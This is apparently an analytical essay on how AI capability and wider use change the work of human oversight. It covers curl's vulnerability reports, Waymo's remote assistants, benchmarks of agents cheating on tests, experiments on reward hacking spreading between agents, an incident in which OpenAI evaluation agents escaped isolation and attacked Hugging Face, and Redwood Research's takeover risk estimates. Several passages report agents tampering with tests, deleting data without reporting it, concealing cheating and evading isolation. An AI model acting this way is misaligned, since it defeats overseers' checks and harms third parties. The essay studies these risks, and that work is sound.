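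The two readings lead to different predictions about how many faults people catch. If people are supervising differently and doing it well, they should still find most serious faults despite reading fewer lines. An organisation could test this by planting known faults in agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, who want AI developers to instruct a system to sabotage experiments, then check whether their oversight catches it. Comments and interruptions cannot replace such a test because they show only when a person noticed something.

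## Do smarter models lighten the load or add to it?

A software company can decide how much AI-written code to send its reviewers, but the maintainers of a public project have less control because anyone can send them work. Better models brought more work for the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, even though the reports they had to check became much more accurate. Driverless taxis are a counterexample, since one person on duty now covers about 43 of Waymo's cars. Most of the difference seems to depend on whether there is a limit to the tasks people can hand over and whether those people are also responsible for the checking.

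### Better reports, more work

curl transfers data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in about thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and medical devices. Security researchers therefore search its code for vulnerabilities, meaning faults that an attacker could exploit, and report them to the maintainers. For each report, the maintainers have to work out whether the fault is real, how serious it is and how to fix it.

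For years the project paid a reward for each confirmed vulnerability. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and in 2025 under 5% of the reports described a real vulnerability. The maintainers ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a talk from that month in which Stenberg complained about the junk but also said that AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed.

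Junk reports had practically stopped by spring. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports that were confirmed at 15 to 16%, slightly above its level before AI-written reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI to some degree. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double the rate of earlier years. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg counted more than one report a day and said his wife had become worried about his working hours.

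The table applies those rates to every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, using 5% and 15.5% as the confirmed shares.

| | 2025 | Same length of time, spring 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to assess | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 5 | 31 | × 6.2 |
| Everything else | 95 | 169 | × 1.8 |

The share of reports that were wrong fell from 95% to 84.5%, but the number of wrong reports still rose by more than three quarters because there were twice as many reports. To keep the number of wrong reports at 95, the confirmed share would have had to reach 52.5%, and the maintainers would then have had 105 vulnerabilities to fix.

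Many of the reports in "everything else" describe a real bug with no security consequences. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* puts these at about 43% of the reports received in 2026 before November. At that rate, 86 of the 200 reports would describe ordinary bugs, and only 83 would describe no fault at all. The number of worthless reports may therefore have fallen while the total doubled.

Suppose it takes an hour to assess a report and another ten hours to fix and document each real vulnerability. (The hours are invented, and ordinary bugs are left out.) The work then grows from 150 hours to 510. Twice as many reports of the old quality would have taken 300 hours, and the old number of reports at the new quality would have taken 255. Higher volume therefore doubles the work, and better quality multiplies it by a further 1.7. By contrast, a better model halved the checking at the invented company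 with 200 agents. Better models reduce the work of checking their own output, but they add work when people use them to find mistakes that others have made.

Only assessing the reports counts as oversight of AI. Fixing an old flaw is ordinary maintenance, because people wrote most of curl's faulty code long before anyone used AI to search it. But the same few people do both jobs, so fixing real flaws leaves them less time to check reports. Better reports therefore reduced the time available for oversight, while higher volume increased the number to check.

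### A month without reports

In June, curl's maintainers announced that they would accept no vulnerability reports during July. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that they needed rest after about four months of "huge pressure". He didn't expect the flood of reports to be over. Customers with paid support contracts kept their full service, and anyone could still report ordinary bugs. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog.

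Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that the pause went well. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to features and documentation that the reports had crowded out. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract to keep its access. He thought it unlikely that attackers had gained an advantage, but he couldn't rule it out. A quiet month is weak evidence that the reports didn't matter, because a serious flaw can go unnoticed for much longer.

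The pause also did not reduce the supply of reports. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and by November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. In April, Stenberg had expected to publish closer to 50 in all of 2026.

On 26 October the maintainers changed the rules again and began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help. Stenberg says the work per report "does not shrink" this way, though more people may share it. He also accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit publicly known flaws before they are fixed. The shortage of reviewers has therefore made curl's users a little less secure, even though each extra vulnerability the maintainers fixed made the program safer.

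### What better tools still get wrong

In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five (11.1%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

This batch had a lower confirmed share than the average report in 2026, but 41 of its 45 findings, or 91%, identified a real problem, compared with a little under 60% of ordinary reports if the April and November figures are added together. The maintainers had also become stricter about what they called a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share even if the tool stays the same. The confirmed share is therefore a poor measure of a model's accuracy unless the standard for confirming is constant.

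Many of the findings were correct but hardly worth having. AI tools try combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use and find faults that no user has ever run into. The reports are also very long. When Stenberg wrote about the batch, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

The maintainers still have to read the trivial reports to find the serious ones. An Anthropic employee used the same service to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it, although the attack would be very hard to carry out. The project had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

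### How much can one project show?

The number of reports rose partly because more people were using AI to search for flaws (breadth) and partly because the tools had become good enough to make searching worthwhile (capability). curl's records don't separate the two. For example, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* recounts that in June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits, working in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and left the maintainers with 22 issues. This added one person to those searching, but that person probably couldn't have produced as long a list with the tools of 2024.

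Some of the improvement may have come from ending the rewards rather than from better models, because people who had been sending junk in the hope of money lost their reason to do so a month before the quality rose. Still, volume kept growing without the money. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, which makes a cause limited to his own project unlikely. But he had asked on social media, where people with the problem were the most likely to answer.

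curl is also an unusually attractive target because so much other software depends on it. A small program with a hundred users could have just as many flaws and receive no reports. And the maintainers published counts of reports, not hours, so nobody can say how much their total workload grew. The case is good evidence that better output can come with more work for the people who check it. It can't show how often that happens elsewhere.

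### Fewer people per car

Driverless taxis are the most promising example of smarter models lightening the load. When a car can't handle a situation, such as confusing roadworks, it can request help from a remote assistant. In February 2026, Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). The cars provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

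With seventy assistants on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. This is less than two minutes per ride, including the time they spend waiting for a car to need help. An ordinary taxi needs a driver for the whole ride.

These figures describe a single moment. Without an earlier ratio for Waymo, they can't show that the work per car has fallen, let alone faster than the fleet has grown. How often the cars request help would be a better measure, but when Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants intervened, none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A low number of assistants per car could also mean that the assistants are overworked.

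Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since loosened, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Waymo's fleet would need 1,000 people on duty under that rule. A company that moved from the Chinese ratio to Waymo's could run 14 times as many cars with the same staff. However, the Chinese ratio was a legal minimum set partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, so it is weak evidence of how much help the cars needed.

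The stronger comparison is with the stage before driverless service, when every car on the road has a human backup behind the wheel. It seems very likely that Waymo, which leads the industry, at some point had more than 70 such cars out at once. If so, fewer people are watching its 3,000 cars today than were watching its test fleet, and total supervision fell while use grew many times over. This leaves out the engineers who study incidents afterwards and any extra work for the police and fire services.

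The saving came from replacing backup drivers, who have to watch all the time, with remote assistants, who wait for calls and can each serve dozens of cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that this makes the remaining work more demanding, since a car with nobody inside needs far stricter standards for remote help than one with a backup driver.

A company can make that change only once. After that, the number of assistants depends on whether the cars improve as fast as the fleet grows. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had more than 900 vehicles in November 2025 and was aiming for more than 3,000 in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). If it added no assistants, each one would have to cover about 3.3 times as many cars in roughly a year.

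### When does reliability create more work?

If a car uses less fuel per mile, driving gets cheaper and its owner may drive more, which uses up part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. The extra use can exceed the saving, as William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 about coal and more efficient steam engines.

Checking an agent's work is part of the cost of using it. When a model becomes more reliable, each action needs less checking, so delegating gets cheaper and people delegate more. For this purpose the burden equation shortens to W = A × w, where A is the number of actions and w is the average human time per action, errors included. The rebound effect means that A depends on w. A simple way to write this is

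A = k × c^(−ε)

where c is the full cost of delegating an action, k is a constant and ε (the elasticity) measures how strongly use responds to cost. If ε is 2, a 1% fall in cost raises the number of actions by about 2%.

The table shows the effect of a better model that halves the human time per action. In the middle column, human time is the only cost of delegating. In the last column, human time starts as half the cost and computing is the other half, so the total cost falls by only a quarter.

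| Response to cost (ε) | Total work if oversight is the whole cost | Total work if oversight is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 0.58 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 0.67 |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.89 |

For small improvements, total work rises only if ε × s is greater than 1, where s is oversight's share of the cost. The rebound in use therefore has to be strong to cancel the whole saving, so better models don't always make more work for people. If checking is a small part of what an agent costs, quicker checks will hardly change how much people use it.

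Total oversight work can also rise if the price of computing falls, because people will use more agents while each action takes as long to check as before. The calculation also leaves out the harder jobs that people may give a better model, which take longer to check.

Some tasks are limited in number. A better agent won't raise the property manager's 100 repair requests a day to 200, so once the agent is handling all of them, a more reliable model should reduce the checking. Taxi rides can grow much further, but every additional car costs money and takes time to build. Searching for flaws in curl has no such limit. Stenberg describes an almost infinite number of ways to combine its options, and whenever the project publishes a fix, researchers run it through their models to look for similar mistakes nearby. Some people expect the reports to level off within a few years, as they did with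 fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random input to make it fail. That is plausible for old code, but the maintainers keep adding new code.

The formula also assumes that whoever delegates the work is responsible for checking it. Waymo pays its own remote assistants, so it has a reason to slow its expansion if the cars need too much help. The people who send reports to curl pay for their own AI tools, but the maintainers have to spend time assessing the results. Writing a program that demonstrates a vulnerability used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, and Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". Reports have become far easier to send without becoming similarly easier to read. The maintainers' work can therefore grow without limit even when ε is small, because the senders don't take the maintainers' time into account.

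The same thing can happen inside a company, where a developer who submits twice as many changes gets the credit while a colleague has to review them. If managers counted review time against the team that wanted the change, that team would have a reason to submit fewer changes, or changes that are easier to check.

curl's experience is suggestive evidence of a rebound, but it doesn't give a value for ε. A firm that kept some teams on an old model could estimate one by comparing how much each group delegates.

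### A smarter model may still cheat

So far, a better model has meant one that makes fewer mistakes. But a very capable model can also take shortcuts that its user has forbidden, and these require a different kind of checking. A reviewer looking for mistakes can run the code to see whether it works, but if the agent has tampered with the test, the code will appear to work.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with how the work is scored and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still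 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

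The estimates are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little, but chance can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

At these rates, a firm that switched from the worst model to the best could run 78 times as many tasks with the same amount of cheating. That is far more than any of the yearly growth factors for firms or tokens. The rates come from test scenarios and would differ on the firm's own work, but the choice of model could matter more than a year or two of growth in use.

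Better behaviour reduces harm more reliably than it reduces checking, unless the firm deliberately lowers the share of runs that people review. At a cheating rate of 62.8%, someone reading an agent's runs would find cheating in more than half of them and would soon stop using the agent. At 0.8%, the same person would read about 125 runs to find one case, and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking carefully.

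### Do the busiest models behave worse?

An average across models treats each one equally, but harm depends on which models people use most. Suppose a firm sends 8,000 of its 10,000 daily runs to a cheap model that cheats 30% of the time and the other 2,000 to an expensive one that cheats 1% of the time. Cheating would occur in 2,420 runs a day, only 20 of them from the expensive model, so a report on that model alone would miss nearly all of the firm's cheating. Moving half of the cheap model's runs to the expensive one would cut the total to 1,260.

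Real use may follow this pattern. The worst score went to a model from Flash, Google's faster, cheaper line. Free Gemini accounts now offer only Flash-Lite. Firms often choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they cost less, and all four of those tested did worse than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But this is far from proof. Flash-Lite is a different model from Gemini 3.8 Flash and may behave differently, and most people with free accounts are asking a chatbot questions, which gives it little chance to tamper with anything. Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to an older generation than Google's other models in the table, so its age or training may explain its score better than its price does. Settling the question would require combining cheating rates with the number of agent runs on each model, and suppliers seldom publish those numbers.

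The seven lowest rates in the ranking all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which could also suggest that smarter models cheat less, but earlier tests give a reason for doubt. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable. The institute gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits and used another AI model to look for attempts to exceed them, which every model made at least some of the time.

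The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates for each model. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. With 475 runs per model, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so the OpenAI figures are consistent with no change over the three releases. All these rates are minimums, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

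AISI concludes that the way developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats. The later results fit that conclusion, because models from the same company tend to have similar cheating rates. The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 also fits, but the newer model may be both more capable and better trained, and the two scores alone can't separate the effects of capability and training.

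A capable model that cheats is also harder to check. When the institute asked models about their behaviour afterwards, the models often didn't mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Staff therefore still read through records of the runs before publishing a result, which slows their work. A model that cheats as often as its predecessor could add to that work if its shortcuts are harder to spot.

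## Do many connected agents create problems that single agents do not?

Connected agents' errors can be related, and then a company can't work out how many reviewers it needs by multiplying one agent's rate of mistakes and cheating by the number of agents. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, and agents that can see each other's work can copy its faults. In one set of experiments, agents that cheated 7% of the time alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had worked.

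### How quickly do connections multiply?

A group of n agents has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, because each agent can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying by n counts every pair twice. When the invented company tripled its agents from 200 to 600, its possible pairs rose about ninefold, from 19,900 to 179,700. If staff had to check what passed between every pair, their work would grow roughly with the square of the number of agents.

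The formula gives an upper limit on links between pairs. Real networks have far fewer, because an agent that handles refunds has no reason to contact one that schedules cleaners, and every message costs money. If each agent deals with six others, a network of 256 agents has 768 links out of a possible 32,640, and doubling the number of agents only doubles the number of links. Links grow faster than agents only if each agent gains links as the network grows.

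Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, apart from using coding tools that split a job among several agents. Where companies did combine agents, one usually passed a customer's query to another, and often only one was active at a time. A reviewer can follow this arrangement almost as easily as the work of a single agent.

Agents can affect each other without anyone linking them, for example when two employees' assistants edit the same calendar. A file that 100 agents can read and change needs only 100 connections, but one agent's mistake can reach the other 99. A reviewer who finds a wrong figure in the file has to work out which agent wrote it and which agents have used it since. Suppose the invented company triples its number of agents, and each review takes twice as long because the average decision now passes through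 two agents instead of one. If nothing else changes, review work grows sixfold.

### When errors arrive together

Suppose 100 services each fail on 1% of days, and a support team can handle three failures a day. On average, one service fails each day, which is a third of what the team can handle. The table compares services that fail independently with services that share a model and always fail together.

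| | Unrelated faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with more than three failures | 1.8% | 1% |
| Failures on the worst day of a typical year | about 5 | 100 |
| Days the team needs to clear that day's failures | 2 | 34 |

The shared fault overloads the team on fewer days, but each time it leaves more than a month's work. However, a single repair may fix all 100 services. If diagnosis takes most of the time, total work over the year could be lower, although the team would still need far more people on the days when the fault occurs.

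Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, n agents are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model making forecasts, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that one agent managed alone.

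Using models from several suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. That baseline is rather low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

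Similar errors also weaken automated review. At the company whose AI reviewers examined 84% of code changes, they would miss more faults if they shared the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve models tended to fail the same tests. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated.

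Agents that behave identically can cause trouble even when each agent's choice is reasonable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents shared a system that could run a limited number of jobs. Each agent kept resubmitting its requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Checking any one agent's requests would have revealed little, because the harm came from all of them doing the same thing. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they will have different models and histories.

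### Can cheating spread between agents?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, each with its design and planned analysis recorded before it began. They covered six models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions banned code written just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could respond honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

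Agents working in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code that passed the tests as accepted. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. At those rates, if one agent in a team of 16 had a cheat accepted and the other 15 saw it, about 14 of them would cheat in the next round, compared with fewer than one if they had seen only honest work.

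In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no example of cheating to follow. Vaid traced most of this cheating to a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

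Catching cheats reduced copying by other agents but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid's two explanations, which could both be true, are that acceptance acts as permission and that the record shows agents a method that works. In another experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but 68% of the time when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before acceptance than after it. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record and 82% when it was marked as accepted.

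The error rate, e, in the burden equation can therefore vary for the same model, depending on what cheating by other agents has already gone undetected, so a cheat that a reviewer misses may create much more work than repairing that cheat alone.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted a cheater in each. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted it. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid planted only the first cheater. In some networks, honest agents also posted warnings. If these warnings reduced cheating, fewer agents would have a cheating neighbour, which would widen the gap even if neighbours had no influence. The networks also worked on two different problems.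 Cheating reached 30% of agents on the first when nobody posted warnings, but none of the 3,055 agents working on the second cheated.

The results also depend on the model. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating could spread even from small models to stronger ones. Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily in that study.

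These experiments don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that agents could pass only by cheating. A company's agents can usually finish their work without cheating, so they would have less reason to copy a cheat. But agents in real systems do sometimes get impossible tasks, and one such task led to a serious incident in July 2026.

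### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the attackers gained access to its servers and some private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, learned during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

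Many of the evaluation's tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents given such tasks worked together on ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Many already had the answers the evaluation required, but their written reasoning shows that they expected another check on how they got them. OpenAI's version of the evaluation had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

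As in Vaid's experiments, agents responded to one another's approval. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO". Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from moving private data.

The incident also shows how much work a group of agents can leave for people. METR had about 1,300 records of agent runs, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years to read them full-time. The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw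 no sign that the agents lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

### Was it the number of agents or their capability?

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances on the task, and the others learned from the results, which a lone agent could not have done. But METR is cautious because it is hard to tell how much the cooperation helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

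A group of agents is also more likely to succeed because it makes more attempts. If each agent independently has a chance p of finding a particular weakness, the chance that at least one of n agents finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but 700 agents have a 50% chance. A model twice as likely to succeed would need only 350 agents for the same chance. Numbers and capability can therefore substitute for each other, but no number of agents is enough if p is zero. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same weaknesses, so 700 copies are less likely to succeed than 700 independent agents.

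Capability may have contributed to the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that the company trained it "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar in scale. This split would be strong evidence that the internal model's training mattered if the model powered far fewer than 95% of all the agents OpenAI launched, but neither report gives that figure. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for an exceptionally long time drove most of the activity.

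Missing safeguards may explain more than either. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation more than a hundredfold. It also says its existing monitoring, which was not running on the evaluation, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This explanation suits OpenAI because it suggests its products are safer than the models it tested. But OpenAI admits that a team had noticed messages between agents in late May, and that the leaders handling a related security problem in July did not know how significant those messages were.

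On this evidence, a capable and persistent model without its usual safeguards made the attack possible, and the number of agents made it larger and probably faster. To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment, changing the number of agents, the model and the safeguards one at a time. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had blocked access to the internal model.

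The incident also shows that counting only authorised connections can be misleading. OpenAI had intended these agents to have no links to each other, so the count would have been zero. But they all had access to the same internal software service and used it to exchange messages, which made 719,400 pairs possible among 1,200 agents.

### Could a group have abilities that none of its members has?

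Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of more limited agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". They expect businesses to buy cheaper specialists because the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs. These specialists can pass each task to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. As common standards make agents easier to connect, the network becomes denser and can do more. If connecting them stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and any general intelligence will arrive later.

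In one example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them with code, and a coordinator combines the results. None of the four can produce the report alone. But the example doesn't establish much about cooperation, because the group's advantage could come from its tools. A single agent with all four sets of tools might do the job just as well.

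*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups that had the same tools and computing budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents. On financial analysis, the best group did 80.8% better than a single agent. On tasks that require planning a sequence of steps, every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in a group have to summarise what they know for one another, which uses part of the computing budget and loses information.

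Groups also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This is a serious objection to patchwork AGI, because groups would add less as models improve. But the 45% is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains less than two-fifths of the variation in results. A fixed budget also rules out one of the main attractions of using many agents, that they can put far more computing into a problem at once.

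Anthropic's tests of agent groups gave mixed results. A team of 45 cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the team used four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities per token. In another test, four agents each held some of the facts needed for a decision. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Better models may therefore work better in groups but gain less from doing so.

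Tomašev and colleagues describe a future network and accept that nobody may recognise when it becomes generally intelligent. They suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone. The test is fair only if the single agent has the same tools, information and computing budget as the group. Otherwise, an overseer could mistake the effect of more tools or computing for a new collective ability.

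## Which risks depend on capability rather than reach?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI, so no survey of AI adoption would have counted them. People who think capability matters more than reach can accept that wider use creates most of the daily checking. They argue that the worst outcomes depend on what the strongest models can do, and that very few users could be enough to cause one. This is a strong argument about expected harm, but it is much weaker when applied to how many hours of oversight work AI creates.

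### How capability raises risk

A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a 2025 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, gives three reasons the danger grows as models improve.

One such risk is serious misalignment, which becomes more likely as models become more capable. Greenblatt worries that a model could strategically deceive its developers and work against them without their detecting it or training it out. He expects more capable models to be better at hidden reasoning, which makes this easier. He also expects developers to rely more on methods that make misalignment more likely, such as reward-based training on long tasks. But he thinks the risk is substantially lower if models keep reasoning in text that people can read, so it depends on how developers build a model as well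 as on how capable it is.

Another reason is that people use better models more and give them wider permissions. Greenblatt wrote in 2025 that companies kept AI out of high-stakes work mostly because it wasn't good enough to be worth using there. He expects companies to eventually run powerful models at massive scale without supervision, because this will be very productive.

Better models can also do more damage with the opportunities they get. A misaligned model could slowly weaken a company's computer security or spoil its safety research while appearing to do its job. It could also escape the company's control. Taking power from humanity would be much harder, even if the company had recklessly made escape easy.

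Suppose a new generation of models doubles the chance of serious misalignment, the number of opportunities to cause harm, and the chance that each attempt succeeds. These effects multiply, so the overall risk grows about eightfold as long as the probabilities are small. Greenblatt expects risk to rise rapidly around the point when AI can replace large parts of human intellectual work.

Evidence on whether misalignment gets worse with capability is mixed. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Greenblatt says that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. If people give better models harder tasks, they could see more of this behaviour even if the models are no less honest. This behaviour falls well short of strategic deception. The British government's AI Security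 Institute found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable.

Wider use could also cause misalignment. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model with largely harmless motivations can develop dangerous ones while people are using it, and that these can spread. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied each other's cheating on an impossible task. This gives the idea some support, although copying a cheat isn't a lasting change of motive. If the argument is right, running more agents creates more chances for the problem to start, so part of the misalignment risk comes from wider use.

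### One author's estimates

Greenblatt has made rough guesses about how bad the risks would be from AI that speeds up AI research by different amounts. He states each guess as an equivalent chance of AI takeover, so 5% means the risks are about as bad as a 5% chance of takeover.

| Effect of AI on AI research | Equivalent chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 0.25% |
| Ten times as fast | 5% |
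| Just capable enough to automate it fully | 25% |

These numbers are his own judgement rather than measurements, and he calls them very uncertain. In making them, he also assumed that the company makes no specific effort to deal with hidden misalignment, so they aren't forecasts for a careful company.

By these guesses, risk grows 20-fold between the first two rows while the speed-up grows 3.3-fold, so risk rises roughly as the speed-up to the power of 2.5 (ln 20 ÷ ln 3.33). If every use of AI carried the same small risk, use would have to grow 20-fold to increase total risk as much. That would take more than seven years at the recent growth rate of US firm adoption, or about two years at the growth rate of Google's token volume.

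But capability accounts for only part of the 20-fold rise. Greenblatt assumes that companies will also give better models wider permissions, so the estimates already include some of the effect of breadth. If wider permissions accounted for a factor of four, for example, everything else would account for a factor of five.

### When better models cause wider use

Weak capability can limit how widely AI is used, as it has in the military. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues that AI systems have mostly been too weak to analyse complex intelligence reliably or plan whole operations. It expects trust to become the main limit as models improve (CNAS, 2026).

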